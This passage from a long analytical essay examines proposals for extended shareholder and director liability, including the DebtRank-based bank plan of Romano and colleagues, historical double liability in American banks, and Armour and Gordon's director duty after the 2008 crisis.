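Small shareholders posed a different problem, because suing them might cost more than they owed. Here Grundfest relied on Janet Cooper Alexander, a specialist in civil procedure. She argued that an individual state could not impose the rule effectively, because its courts might lack authority over shareholders elsewhere and another state's law might govern their liability. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman had thought that any state could adopt unlimited liability and enforce it against shareholders in other states. Their 1992 reply relies instead on federal legislation, which Alexander herself thought could work. Congress would send all claims from a catastrophe to one court, stop shareholders from relitigating who caused it, and make them pay the costs of collection. That would meet most of Alexander's objection, but it is a much bigger undertaking than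 changing one state's tort law.

No American statute can make a foreign court collect from a foreign shareholder, and Hansmann and Kraakman accept that this is the hardest case. They suggest that in hazardous industries at least 60% of a company's shareholders should be American residents, institutions with substantial assets in the United States, or investors from countries that have agreed by treaty to let American courts reach them. The 60% figure is only an illustration. A company could avoid the requirement by buying a very large amount of insurance. Even if the requirement worked, 40% of the shortfall could go unpaid, because under a pro rata rule the shareholders within reach owe only their own part.

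### Why bank shareholders might owe a fixed sum instead

After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers turned to banks so large or so closely tied to others that their failure could bring down the financial system. Regulators call these banks systemically important financial institutions. Governments tend to rescue them, so their owners can take the profits from risky lending and leave taxpayers with much of the loss. *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions* (Romano, Enriques and Macey, 2020) sets out the fullest plan for making those owners pay. The plan aims to remove the incentive to take excessive risks that an expected rescue creates, not to make shareholders pay for all the harm a failing bank causes.

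They reject unlimited liability partly because tort law would miss most of that harm. Suppose a failing bank cannot repay a carmaker, the carmaker cuts its orders, and one of its suppliers goes bankrupt. The supplier has suffered pure economic loss, a financial loss without injury or damage to property, which courts generally refuse to compensate. If they began compensating it, almost any business that failed in a recession might have a claim, and courts would spend years deciding which bankruptcies the bank had caused.

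The law could make shareholders pay for the rescue instead. But politicians decide its cost during a crisis, and some might find it popular to plan a generous rescue at the expense of large investors. Shareholders could neither predict the bill nor do much to reduce it. Making shareholders liable to the bank's lenders would be no better, according to Romano and colleagues. Lenders would watch the bank less closely and charge it less interest, which might cancel the effect on shareholders, and people outside the bank would be no safer.

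They also argue that full liability could close down useful banks. In their example, a bank has an even chance of surviving or failing. If it survives, it earns $70 and the rest of the economy gains $40. If it fails, it causes $100 of harm. On average society gains $5, but a bank that paid for all the harm would lose $15, so it would not operate. If the rest of the economy gained less than $30 when the bank survived, the bank would do more harm than good and ought to close. Anyone who uses this argument to defend a liability cap in another industry therefore has to show that the industry brings large benefits for which it is not paid.

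### How much each shareholder would owe

The old American rule of double liability tied the extra payment to a share's par value, the nominal amount printed on it. Par value is now meaningless as a measure of what a share is worth. In August 2019 an Apple share cost $193.34 and had a par value of $0.00001. Romano and colleagues would instead base the payment on the average market price over twelve months, ending one month before the event that makes shareholders liable. A collapse in price just before a failure would therefore hardly reduce what shareholders owe. If a $100 share doubled in price for a single day, the average would rise only to $100.27.

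They then adjust the payment for the damage the bank could do to the financial system. Economists who study networks have a measure for this, called DebtRank, which estimates how much of the network, by value, one institution's distress would affect. It runs from zero to one. With P for the average share price and D for the bank's DebtRank, the payment per share is:

P × (1 + D)

A bank with an average share price of $100 and a DebtRank of 0.6 would cost its shareholders $160 a share. The aim is to make investors with stakes in several banks watch the most dangerous one most closely.

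The paper's stated formula conflicts with other passages, which fit a smaller payment of P × D. One passage puts the maximum liability at the average share price, but the formula allows twice that. Another says that a bank with a DebtRank of 0.5 would expose investors to five times as much liability per dollar as a bank with a DebtRank of 0.1. That is correct for P × D, but under the stated formula the liability would be only about 36% higher.

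| DebtRank | Payment on a $100 share, P × (1 + D) | Payment on a $100 share, P × D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $110 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $150 | $50 |
| 1.0 | $200 | $100 |

A legislature would have to choose between the stated formula, which charges owners of every such bank at least the full value of their shares, and the smaller payment, which concentrates the burden on the banks at the centre of the network.

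Either way, capped liability does more to prevent disasters than to compensate victims. The debt-free firm in the earlier example had $20 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and it would not spend $150 million a year to halve that chance. If its owners had to pay another $20 billion after a disaster, they would stand to lose $40 billion in all. Halving the chance would then save them an average of $200 million a year, more than the $150 million cost. But the extra $20 billion would cover only a quarter of the $80 billion that the firm could not pay.

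### What would trigger the payment, and who would make it

Insolvency is the natural trigger for liability under a rule that protects victims, but it works badly for banks that governments are likely to save. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, allows the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, to take over a failing institution and wind it down. Romano and colleagues would make shareholders liable when that process begins or when the bank enters ordinary bankruptcy. If these were the only triggers, shareholders of the most dangerous banks might escape liability because the government would rescue those banks before they failed.

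They therefore add a second trigger, which is government support of any kind above a small threshold. They suggest 10% of the bank's market value. Support would include a guarantee that helped a healthy bank buy the troubled one. So shareholders could owe money while their bank was still open and paying its debts. A fixed threshold would also give them a reason to lobby for support just below it.

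Everyone who had held shares during the previous twelve months would pay in proportion to how long they had held them, so selling in the last few days would save very little. Someone with ten shares, at an average price of $1, in a bank with a DebtRank of 0.5 would owe $15 after holding them for the whole year and $7.50 after holding them for half of it. This is easier to administer than Hansmann and Kraakman's search for the right date, but a year may be too short. Romano and colleagues mention that one investor discovered the problems in the American housing market more than two years before the crisis. Shareholders who profited from the reckless years but sold before the twelve months began would pay nothing.

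Liability would be strict, so shareholders could not escape it by proving that they had watched the bank carefully. Otherwise, a court would have to judge each investor's conduct separately, and large investors know far more than judges about how to supervise a bank. When a fund owns the shares, the fund and the firm that manages it would be jointly liable, since the fund has the money and the manager has the expertise.

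### Borrowing more, or hiding the shares

Extra liability makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, so companies have a reason to borrow instead. Each remaining dollar of shares then carries more of the potential liability, which makes shares more expensive still. Romano and colleagues call this one of the most devastating criticisms of extra liability. Banks have limited room to replace shares with debt because regulators already require them to raise a minimum proportion of their funds from shareholders, but most other companies face no such minimum.

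The plan also reduces shareholders' liability if their bank holds more capital than required. If the requirement were 8%, shareholders of a bank that just met it would bear the full liability. At 12% they would owe half, and at 16% nothing beyond their investment. Owners could therefore choose between paying after a failure and putting in more money beforehand, which makes failure less likely. Another industry could copy this scale only if a regulator first decided how much capital its firms needed.

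The cap is low and known in advance, so few large investors would be unable to pay, but some might still try to avoid paying. Romano and colleagues suggest a penalty for a rich investor who gets a poor one to hold shares for them. If the poor investor reported the scheme, the rich one would pay three times the liability and the poor one would keep two-thirds of the money. On a liability of $160, the rich investor would pay $480 and the poor one would collect $320, so it would be foolish for the rich investor to trust anyone with the shares. If a company held shares through a subsidiary with few assets, courts would automatically make the parent pay this particular debt.

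Their answer on foreign shareholders is much weaker. They say only that the growth of international arbitration has removed most of the problem. But arbitration normally requires consent, so it would help only if buying the shares counted as agreeing to arbitrate.

Either the FDIC or the government would collect the money, to pay for this rescue or later ones. Romano and colleagues treat where the money goes as secondary, because they care mainly about deterrence. Businesses ruined by the bank's failure would receive nothing directly. The reform would also lower the price of existing bank shares as soon as investors expected it. Romano and colleagues would compensate current shareholders for part of that loss, possibly from the deposit insurance fund. Hansmann and Kraakman would instead delay their rule for about two years to give investors time to sell or insure.

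### Selling the exposure to someone else

Shareholders who did not want this risk could pay somebody else to take it. In 2012 the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown proposed a contract for this, the shareholder liability swap. The seller would receive a premium and pay the shareholder's bill if the government rescued the bank, much as the seller of a credit default swap pays a bondholder when a borrower defaults. Romano and colleagues expect the new swap's price to be a useful warning. Credit default swap prices understate the danger at a bank that the government would save, because a rescue usually protects its bondholders. The price of a shareholder liability swap would reflect that danger, because the swap would pay out on a rescue.

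They believe the market would develop more easily under a cap. The seller would know the size of the payment and would only have to estimate the chance of making it, whereas the cost of an unlimited rescue is hard to predict. They cite the legal scholar Michael Simkovic's point that insurers prefer risks similar to past ones. They also expect insurers to watch the banks they cover, as insurers of municipal bonds already watch the issuers, and to raise the premium when a bank takes more risk. That would help investors in index funds, which spend little time on any single company.

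Insurance preserves the incentive to be careful only if the insurer prices risk accurately and can pay when claims come due. Both are doubtful in a financial crisis. AIG had sold enormous amounts of credit protection before 2008, and the American government had to rescue it. Under the plan of Romano and colleagues, shareholders would still owe the money if their insurer failed. Investors who thought their insurance protected them would then have to pay during a crisis.

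### Letting owners choose, or pooling their liability

Conti-Brown's swap was part of a plan for elective liability, in which the shareholders of each large bank would choose between unlimited liability for the cost of a rescue and a much larger capital cushion of 15% to 20%. Romano and colleagues object that this offers only two options, both harsh. A regulator would set the capital requirement and may pick the wrong figure, while politicians in a panic would determine the cost of a rescue. But if most banks chose to hold the extra capital, the system would become safer without anyone having to collect from shareholders.

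Anat Admati, Peter Conti-Brown and Paul Pfleiderer proposed a different solution in 2012, the liability holding company. A separate company would own a bank's shares and a pool of other assets, and would be liable for the bank's losses. Investors would buy shares in the holding company and could lose no more than they had paid for them. This avoids most of the difficulties of collection, since the assets are in one place before anything goes wrong. But the protection can never exceed the assets in the pool, so someone has to decide in advance how large the pool should be and make sure that the company does not spend or lend it.

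### Charging only the owners in control

If small investors can't prevent a disaster and can't easily be made to pay for it, the law might exempt them and place liability on the owners who have power over the firm. Steven Schwarcz has proposed this for "shadow banks", firms such as hedge funds that do some of the work of banks. Investors who also manage these firms would be liable for a multiple of their investment. Charles Goodhart and Rosa Lastra would place the most liability on shareholders who own more than 5% of a bank. Those who own between 2% and 5% could avoid extra liability by giving up their votes.

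Romano and colleagues doubt that thresholds like these would work. Investors might keep their stakes just below the line, and if many of the middle group gave up their votes, the few largest shareholders would gain more power over the bank. Hansmann and Kraakman had raised a similar problem with making only parent companies liable. If the rule covered only wholly owned subsidiaries, the parent could escape it by selling 5% of the shares. If it covered any majority stake, the parent could keep 49% and still run the company, as long as the other shares were spread among many shareholders. They therefore wanted to make all shareholders liable, even though they expected that shareholders in listed companies would seldom have to pay.

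A rule based on who actually controls a company, whatever the size of their stake, avoids that arithmetic. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes a federal statute of this kind for companies doing business in the United States. It would apply only to people who exercised control, unlike an earlier plan by the legal scholar Nina Mendelson, which would also cover those who merely could have. LoPucki's statute would hold liable whoever was in control when the company did wrong, so a controller could not escape by selling before the harm appeared. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit, whereas Hansmann and Kraakman's rule might require thousands.

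LoPucki supports reform with an estimate that the risks firms can pass on under limited liability cost the economy 20% of GDP. That figure deserves considerable scepticism, because Akey and Appel could not calculate whether even a single court ruling had left society better or worse off. Their finding that controlling owners respond to liability is better evidence for LoPucki's rule than the GDP estimate.

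The rule would be most effective against parent companies and founders who run their own firms. It would be less effective where control is hard to prove or the controller's wealth is small relative to the harm. A large company with scattered shareholders may have no controlling owner. LoPucki would also impose liability on people who control a company without owning shares, and in a large company with scattered shareholders, those people would most likely be its managers.

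## What happened where shareholders were liable for more than they invested?

From the 1860s to the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks faced double liability, the capped rule that Romano and colleagues used as the basis for their plan. Thousands of banks failed under this rule, and officials recorded what the shareholders paid. Some states kept limited liability for the banks they chartered, so researchers can compare similar banks under different rules. There is much less evidence on unlimited liability and on companies other than banks.

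### Double liability in American banks

In 1863 Congress created national banks, which have a federal charter instead of a state one, and a year later it added double liability. Someone who held shares with a par value of $100 could owe up to another $100 if the bank failed. Senator John Sherman, who proposed the clause, said it would make creditors' protection "ample beyond all danger" (Tufts and Tufts, 2021, *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks*). Each shareholder was liable only for a proportional share, because the statute made shareholders responsible "equally and ratably, and not one for another" (reproduced in Hendrickson, 2014, *Contingent Liability, Capital Requirements, and Financial Reform*).

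Par value then equalled the capital that shareholders had paid in, so it meant more than it does for a modern company. But banks also built up capital from retained profits. By the late 1920s, paid-in capital was only about half of the average state bank's total capital, according to *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021). Despite its name, double liability therefore added only about 50% to what the owners of such a bank stood to lose, measured by its accounts.

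Most states adopted the same rule for the banks they chartered. In Colorado, shareholders could owe twice the par value of their shares, and in California they faced unlimited liability. Of the 39 states that introduced double liability, 32 did so before they had a banking department. Legislators may have seen it as a cheap substitute for inspectors.

When a national bank failed, its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), appointed a receiver. The receiver sold the bank's assets and sent each shareholder a demand for payment, called an assessment. Congress had not said how receivers should enforce these demands, so the courts worked out the details over several decades. Receivers could assess shareholders more than once as a bank's losses became clearer, and could charge interest on late payments. A shareholder who also had a deposit at the bank had to pay the assessment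 without deducting the deposit, then claim the deposit alongside the other depositors.

The courts also dealt with attempts to escape liability. Anyone listed as a shareholder in the bank's register usually owed the assessment, even after selling the shares, unless they had tried in good faith to report the sale and the bank had neglected to record it. An insider who nominally sold shares to an associate with no money remained liable. If a holding company owned the shares, the assessment passed through to its shareholders. Some states kept a seller liable for up to a year if the buyer became insolvent.

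These rules are relevant to Grundfest's worry that shares in dangerous companies would end up with people from whom creditors could not collect. Martin Van Buren similarly warned that double liability would attract bank shareholders of "low character". Aldunate and colleagues cite several historical studies and conclude that the evidence does not support this fear. But those banks' investors could not easily use the options, funds and foreign intermediaries that Grundfest had in mind.

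### How much receivers collected

Receivers of national banks demanded $181 million from shareholders and collected $95 million, or 52%. Tufts and Tufts calculate that this money made up 16% of all payments to depositors and other uninsured creditors. These creditors had claims of $942.9 million and recovered 63 cents on the dollar. They would have recovered about 53 cents without the shareholders' money, and about 72 cents if every shareholder had paid in full.

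Depositors' protection depended heavily on who owned the bank, because collection rates varied widely between banks. Receivers collected less than 18% of what they demanded in the worst tenth of cases and more than 85% in the best tenth. They collected 75% in Massachusetts, 25% in Nevada and 16% in the District of Columbia.

This record supports Hansmann and Kraakman's claim that officials can collect from large numbers of shareholders, although they collected only about half of what the shareholders owed. They might collect a larger share from shareholders of a modern industrial company. Many shareholders of failed banks were managers and directors, whose own finances often collapsed along with the bank. A pension fund with a small stake in a chemical company would usually still be solvent after an explosion at one of the company's plants.

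### Banks that closed before they failed

Double liability may have protected more depositors by making owners close weak banks early. Of the 14,394 national banks that the OCC chartered in its first 72 years, 5,907 went into voluntary liquidation, meaning they closed and paid their depositors in full while they still could. *To Establish a More Effective Supervision of Banking* (White 2011) argues that double liability led shareholders to monitor managers carefully and liquidate banks early. Managers often owned many of the shares, so those who best understood a bank's condition also had the most to lose by keeping it open too long.

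Hendrickson cites a 1992 history of double liability by the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, which estimates that depositors' losses from 1865 to 1934 were 0.044% of total liabilities. That figure presumably includes the liabilities of banks that never failed, since creditors of the failed ones lost 37% of their claims. It suggests that depositors lost little under the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much double liability contributed to that result. Owners also close banks that are merely unprofitable, and nobody knows how many of the 5,907 banks would have stayed open under limited liability.

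Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) report that 19% of the national banks operating between 1863 and 1934 failed at some point, against 13% of all commercial banks between 1935 and 2023. Banks were more likely to fail in the period when double liability applied, but this comparison cannot isolate the rule's effect because the government began insuring deposits at almost the same time as it abandoned the rule.

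### Why Congress abandoned the rule

More than a third of American commercial banks disappeared during the Great Depression. Receivers sent assessments to shareholders who had already lost much of their wealth, and many could not pay. Share ownership had spread during the boom of the 1920s, so many of those assessed had played no part in running their bank. Their resentment grew into a political movement against double liability.

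In 1933 Congress created federal deposit insurance, which seemed to protect depositors better, and allowed national banks to issue new shares without double liability. A 1935 law let them remove it from existing shares from July 1937. Macey and Miller thought abolishing double liability was a mistake, and Macey later co-wrote Romano and colleagues' plan. Abolition shows how hard it may be for a legislature to keep such a rule when many small investors have to pay at once during a slump, but it is not evidence that double liability had failed to make banks safer.

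### Whether shareholders took less risk

Double liability should have made a bank's owners more cautious, but it also gave depositors less reason to watch the bank. In *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) modelled both effects and concluded that the larger one could not be predicted from theory alone.

The effect on borrowing is just as uncertain. Owners with extra liability may want their bank to borrow less, but depositors may lend it more because they feel safer. Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, found that banks in states with extra liability borrowed less and made fewer loans for each dollar of capital. They used the different dates on which states adopted and abandoned the rule, which is better than comparing states at a single moment. However, *Skin in the Game?*, an early draft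 of the study, used statewide totals of bank balance sheets, which can hide differences in the size and location of banks. The economic historian Howard Bodenhorn found instead that banks borrowed more after they became subject to double liability.

Anderson and colleagues had a cleaner comparison, although it covered only two states. National banks had double liability everywhere, while state banks had it in New York but not in New Jersey. They compared the gap between national and state banks in New York with the same gap in New Jersey. All the state banks in the sample belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so they faced the same regulatory requirements as national banks. Between December 1925 and June 1929, double liability made no statistically significant difference to how much cash or capital banks held.

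Cash and capital are poor measures of risk, though, because a bank with plenty of both can still make reckless loans. Two studies measured volatility instead. Benjamin Esty's 1998 study of 84 listed state banks in California, Illinois and Missouri found that returns were more volatile under limited liability. But Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson studied around 40 listed banks in New York City between 1929 and 1933 and found that those with limited liability had less volatile assets. Both samples are small and leave out the unlisted country banks that failed most often.

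### Whether the rule held in a general crisis

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, used state-level data from 1892 to 1930 and concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. States with limited liability had more bank failures than states with double liability in normal times, but fewer in crises, especially in 1930.

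Other studies do not show the same pattern. Tyler Goodspeed, who studied American banks before 1863, found that those with limited liability were more likely to fail in the Panic of 1837, but not in ordinary years. Kris Mitchener found no significant relation between shareholder liability and bank closures in American counties between 1929 and 1933. Christopher Colvin found that liability rules made a negligible difference to small Dutch banks in the crisis of the 1920s, but those banks had chosen their own rules, and safer banks may have chosen differently from riskier ones.

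Aldunate and colleagues carried out the most careful test. They followed about 4,200 individual state banks from the end of 1928 to February 1933 in six states with limited liability and six neighbouring states with double liability. They divided some states to form eight pairs of areas, keeping each pair within a single Federal Reserve district because the regional reserve banks responded to the crisis in different ways. They required national banks to have failed at similar rates in both areas of a pair, which suggests that the Depression had hit both equally hard. They also compared only banks of similar size. Before this restriction, state banks in the double liability states were four times as large on average, and small banks failed more often, so a simple comparison would have overstated the benefit of double liability.

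Banks with limited liability did worse on most measures:

| Outcome | Difference under limited liability, in percentage points | Relative to double liability banks |
|---|---|---|
| Closed permanently | +3.1 | 20% more |
| Taken over by another bank | +5.9 | 69% more |
| Closed temporarily | −0.9 | 27% fewer |
| Raised new capital while in trouble | +0.7 | 33% more |
| Any of these | +8.4 | 29% more |

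If liability had made no difference, an overall gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The gap was similar among banks too small to switch to a national charter, so risky banks' choice of charter cannot easily explain it. The gap fell to 6.3 points when Aldunate and colleagues allowed for all the other differences in state regulation at once, but with only 12 states, it is hard to separate the effects of so many differences. When they used national banks as a further control, the estimate rose to about 10 points but became less certain, since chance alone would produce an estimate that large roughly 10% of the time.

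Takeovers account for most of the gap, and a takeover is not always a failure. Aldunate and colleagues defend counting takeovers as failures on the grounds that in 84% of the deals for which they had figures, the combined bank wrote down its paid-in capital, which implies that at least one of the banks had suffered serious losses. Their argument is reasonable for the Depression, when few banks had money to buy healthy rivals. Without takeovers, the remaining effect, on permanent closures, is much smaller.

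The study also isolates the effect of double liability on behaviour. A bank with more capital is safer even if it lends as before, because it can absorb larger losses. Under double liability, shareholders paid the extra money only after the bank had failed, so it could not have kept the bank open. The difference in closures therefore arose either because owners ran their banks differently or because depositors trusted them more. The official forms support the first explanation, because overdue loans accounted for much more of the difference than heavy withdrawals did.

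Anderson and colleagues found, however, that during the Depression, banks with limited liability lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months. They attribute this to depositors watching these banks more closely because they had more to lose. Aldunate and colleagues think depositors withdrew their money because these banks were in worse condition. Both explanations may be partly right.

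The banks' records are not detailed enough to show when those with limited liability took their extra risks. In 1928 these banks had borrowed no more than the others and held similar amounts of cash. Either their loans were already worse in ways the accounts did not show, or their owners gambled once the first losses had left them with little to lose.

The comparison of individual banks is stronger evidence than Grossman's state averages, which also stop in the first full year of the Depression. It suggests that double liability reduced failures even in a general crisis. But about 29% of the banks with double liability still got into serious trouble within just over four years.

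### Shareholders who ran the bank

The banking record only partly shows whether liability works when shareholders have little control over the firm, because many of the shareholders were insiders. Federal law required directors of national banks to own at least $1,000 of the bank's stock, and many states had similar rules. Double liability therefore put at risk the personal wealth of the people who approved the loans, as well as that of outside investors. According to the University of Warwick, officers of failed banks also often faced civil liability and criminal investigations, though these applied regardless of what shareholders owed.

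Some researchers believe that double liability became less effective in the 1920s as outsiders bought more of the shares. Aldunate and colleagues found a substantial effect at the end of that decade, but mostly among small local banks, whose managers and directors typically still held large stakes. Nobody has shown the same effect where almost all the shareholders were outsiders. The evidence therefore applies much better to closely held firms than to large listed companies, where liability would have to influence managers mainly through the share price.

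### Unlimited liability in Scotland and California

In Scotland, banks whose shareholders had unlimited liability competed with three older banks whose charters limited it. By 1844 the unlimited banks made up the larger part of the system, so investors were evidently willing to own them. When the City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878, its liquidators repeatedly demanded money from its shareholders, and those who could still pay had to cover what the others could not. Only 254 of its more than 1,000 shareholders remained solvent.

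Parliament responded with the Companies Act 1879, which let unlimited companies limit their shareholders' liability while keeping a reserve that creditors could call on only if the company was wound up. Scotland's unlimited banks did this. They worried that ordinary limited liability would move the risk to depositors, so they kept their shareholders liable for a multiple of their investment, up to a fixed cap.

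Depositors seem to have liked the arrangement. Hendrickson reports that the economists Lewis Evans and Neil Quigley found that deposits at these banks then grew more than twice as fast as at the three with limited liability. Those three asked the government to let them adopt the new rule too. Depositors may have had other reasons to prefer the faster-growing banks. Still, the episode suggests that creditors value a capped claim on shareholders, and that extended liability can survive if it is capped, even after a disaster has discredited unlimited liability.

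Under a pro rata rule, the City of Glasgow Bank's solvent shareholders would not have had to pay for the insolvent ones. California had such a rule, without a cap, for ordinary companies until 1931. The economist Mark Weinstein studied share prices around the change to limited liability and found no clear sign that the change made Californian companies more valuable.

This is some evidence against the view that companies can hardly function without limited liability. But share prices are a weak test of whether the old rule made companies more careful. California's rule covered loans and suppliers' bills as well as accidents, and lenders who lost their claim on the shareholders could charge more interest, offsetting part of the shareholders' gain. Investors may also have expected the change in advance, or thought a large bill too unlikely to affect the price.

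### From depositors to accident victims

The bank evidence may in one respect understate how much extended liability would reduce accidents. Bank owners became more cautious, but depositors who felt protected had less reason to watch their bank, which worked against that caution. Protecting people who live near a chemical plant would not weaken this kind of monitoring, because they have no money in the plant to withdraw.

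However, owners can close early only if they have a warning. A banker can see borrowers falling behind and close while the bank can still repay everyone, but an explosion may bankrupt a company that was profitable the day before. Owners who want to avoid liability for an accident must therefore pay for precautions, or give up the activity, before anything appears to be wrong. Bank failures were also common enough in the 1920s for owners to take the risk seriously, whereas the owners of a hazardous company may never have seen a disaster in their industry.

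Bank failures and accidents also differ in the size of the loss. A bank's creditors can lose no more than the bank owes them, and its assets usually cover a good part of that even after heavy losses. The damage from an accident does not depend on the size of the company's balance sheet. Assessments on shareholders paid creditors of failed national banks about 10 cents for each dollar of their claims, and similar payments would cover a far smaller share of the damage from a large disaster.

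Collecting from shareholders would also be different today. Most banks in the 1920s served a single town or county, and the receiver had a register of shareholders, who often lived nearby. The scattered shareholders of a large listed company are harder to reach, although the funds among them are less likely than a local merchant to be bankrupt when payment is due. The closest modern equivalent of the shareholders in these studies is a founder or parent company that owns a large stake and helps to run the firm.

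## How would directors be made liable for large losses at a solvent firm?

Officers and directors decide how much risk a large listed company takes, so the law could make them pay for their own mistakes instead of collecting from thousands of shareholders. After the 2008 financial crisis, *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) proposed such a rule for banks and similar firms whose failure could damage the whole economy. Directors and officers would owe their firm money after a large loss, even if the firm stayed solvent.

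### Harm that tort law does not reach

Most people hurt by a bank failure suffer pure economic loss, which tort law generally leaves uncompensated. In Armour and Gordon's example of an oil spill, a beachfront hotel with oil in its swimming pool may recover the profits it loses while closed for cleaning, but a hotel several streets inland that loses as many guests usually recovers nothing. Armour and Gordon also point out that a bank causes harm by becoming insolvent, whereas a chemical company may become insolvent because of harm it has already caused. Any damages against the bank would therefore fall due when it had nothing left to pay them with.

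Armour and Gordon are right about the legal rule, but their figures for the harm are too high. The ten American financial firms that failed or needed special help in the crisis had been worth about $1.2 trillion at their peak. Armour and Gordon compare this with a net rescue cost of 3.6% of GDP, which they convert to $5 trillion, and a fall in economic growth, which they convert to $9 trillion. American GDP was then about $14 trillion, so both conversions are roughly ten times too high, and the correct figures are about $0.5 trillion and $0.9 trillion. The public lost far more than the firms' shareholders only if we also count later years of lost output or losses in other countries, which is reasonable to do.

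### How managers can weaken regulation

Regulators could make up for the weakness of tort law by taxing or restricting a bank's risky activities. If the tax equalled the full cost to society, managers who wanted a higher share price would look for safer ways to do business. Armour and Gordon argue that managers often find it cheaper to avoid the rules. Before the crisis, for example, banks had to hold more capital against riskier classes of assets, so they bought the riskiest assets within a class. They also moved business into off-balance-sheet entities that they still guaranteed.

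A firm can also try to change the rules through lobbying, political donations, lawsuits and jobs for former regulators. Armour and Gordon expect managers often to prefer this to investing in safety, because successful lobbying makes a firm's costs predictable, whereas a firm that develops a safer process can't be sure that the regulator won't raise the tax later. They cite a study by the legal scholar John Coates, who found that regulated firms gave more to politicians than other firms did, and that larger donations by regulated firms were associated with higher shareholder returns. This correlation does not show that the donations caused the returns, or that the firms became more dangerous. It does fit Armour and Gordon's modest conclusion that relying on regulation alone is unsafe. They would keep regulation and add director liability.

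### What one failure costs a diversified shareholder

Lawyers usually assume that shareholders want managers to take risks. Gains at some companies tend to offset losses at others, so diversified investors can ignore a risk that affects only one of their companies. A manager has only one job, and so is likely to be more cautious than those investors want. Companies therefore pay managers in shares and options, and courts protect managers from liability when a risky decision turns out badly.

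Armour and Gordon argue that this reasoning fails if one firm's collapse lowers share prices across the market. In their example, a bank's shares are worth $1 million. Its manager owns half, and diversified shareholders own the other half, along with $100 million of shares in other companies. The manager can choose a strategy with a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying the bank, which would cut the value of the shares in other companies by 10%.

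| Average gain or loss | Manager | Diversified shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's shares | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| On other shares | None | −$1,000,000 |
| Total | +$100,000 | −$900,000 |

The bank's share price would rise anyway, because it reflects only the bank's own prospects. Avoiding the bank would not protect diversified investors, because they would miss the $100,000 gain and still bear the $1 million loss. A manager who maximises the share price therefore works against the interests of investors who own most of the market.

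The 10% fall is an assumption, but the diversified shareholders would lose on average if the bank's failure cut other share prices by more than 1%. Studies of the crisis are consistent with the argument. Banks lost more when their chief executives had stronger incentives to raise the share price, and banks with a controlling shareholder had taken more risk. This evidence is indirect, because the studies did not measure what diversified shareholders wanted.

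Armour and Gordon are more cautious about firms other than banks. An accident at a nuclear plant or a deep-sea oil well could also cause widespread losses, but some victims would suffer physical harm and could sue. Governments tend to rescue failing banks, but they may threaten to withdraw the licences of a firm that has caused a disaster. Armour and Gordon think this threat led BP to compensate people for economic losses after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. BP's total charges for the disaster had reached $42.7 billion by its 2013 annual report. Armour and Gordon mention dysfunctional software as one product outside banking that could cause purely economic harm.

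The shareholder argument is also limited because diversified investors lose only when harm falls on companies they own. An accident that killed thousands of people might barely move the stock market.

### The duty and its trigger

Directors would owe the new duty to the firm, as they do their existing duties. A claim would arise when the firm suffered a loss large enough to threaten its stability and misconduct by directors or officers had contributed to it. Armour and Gordon give no figure for the size of the loss. Their example is the $6 billion that the bank JPMorgan Chase lost on its "London Whale" trades in 2012, which would count if poor risk management had helped to cause it. The bank still made a profit that year, so the threshold seems lower than a threat to the firm's stability would suggest. They set the threshold well below insolvency partly because governments rescue large banks,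 and partly because poor risk management causes many smaller losses for every collapse.

Because outside directors do not usually choose a bank's trades or loans, their duty would be to make sure that the firm measures its risks, keeps them within set limits and considers them when it plans its strategy. The standard would be negligence, so directors who never looked into the risks could still be liable. Obeying every regulation would not be a complete defence, because the regulations might be weak. Nor would following common practice, since managers throughout the industry may have the same reasons to take too much risk. A court would ask how much oversight diversified shareholders would have wanted. It could examine an ill-judged takeover, for instance, or controls so loose that traders exceeded their limits.

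Officers have a more direct conflict of interest, because their pay rises with the share price. They would have to disclose the risks of their strategy to an independent committee of the board, which would have to review those risks. If the officers hid risks or the committee's review was inadequate, the officers would have to hand back any share-based pay they had earned from the strategy. The rule would also apply to controlling shareholders, who would have to hand back dividends and capital gains on the same basis.

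Armour and Gordon offer this proposal as a framework for debate. They say they are much more confident that the problem matters than that their solution would work.

### Why a small payment might be enough

The damages a director owed would depend on what they had earned from the job, not on the size of the loss. The American Law Institute, which drafts model legal rules, once considered a cap of three years' fees, and Armour and Gordon think a similar limit might be suitable. To stop insurers from paying the whole sum, they would either ban insurance for it or make directors pay a first part, based on their earnings, before insurance covered the rest. Firms could still pay directors' legal costs, so that directors could fight weak claims.

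Such sums are tiny beside the harm. Senior executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had taken about $1 billion out of their firms in eight years, and even that would have paid for very little of the crisis. But Armour and Gordon argue that personal liability deters more than its size suggests, because the firm pays for most of the precautions. Suppose a director bears a fraction 1/n of their cost, p. The director also expects to pay damages of d, and gives them extra weight, r, out of dislike of risk. The director then minimises p/n + d(1 + r), which is equivalent to minimising:

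p + n × d(1 + r)

So each dollar of expected damages counts n(1 + r) times as much as a dollar of the firm's spending. The debt-free firm in the earlier example had $20 billion of assets and would not spend $150 million a year to halve a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. For an outside director with 0.001% of its shares, worth $200,000, the precautions would cost $1,500 a year and save $1,000 by halving the chance of losing the shares. The director would do better to approve them if neglecting them also meant owing the firm a little over $50,000 after a disaster.

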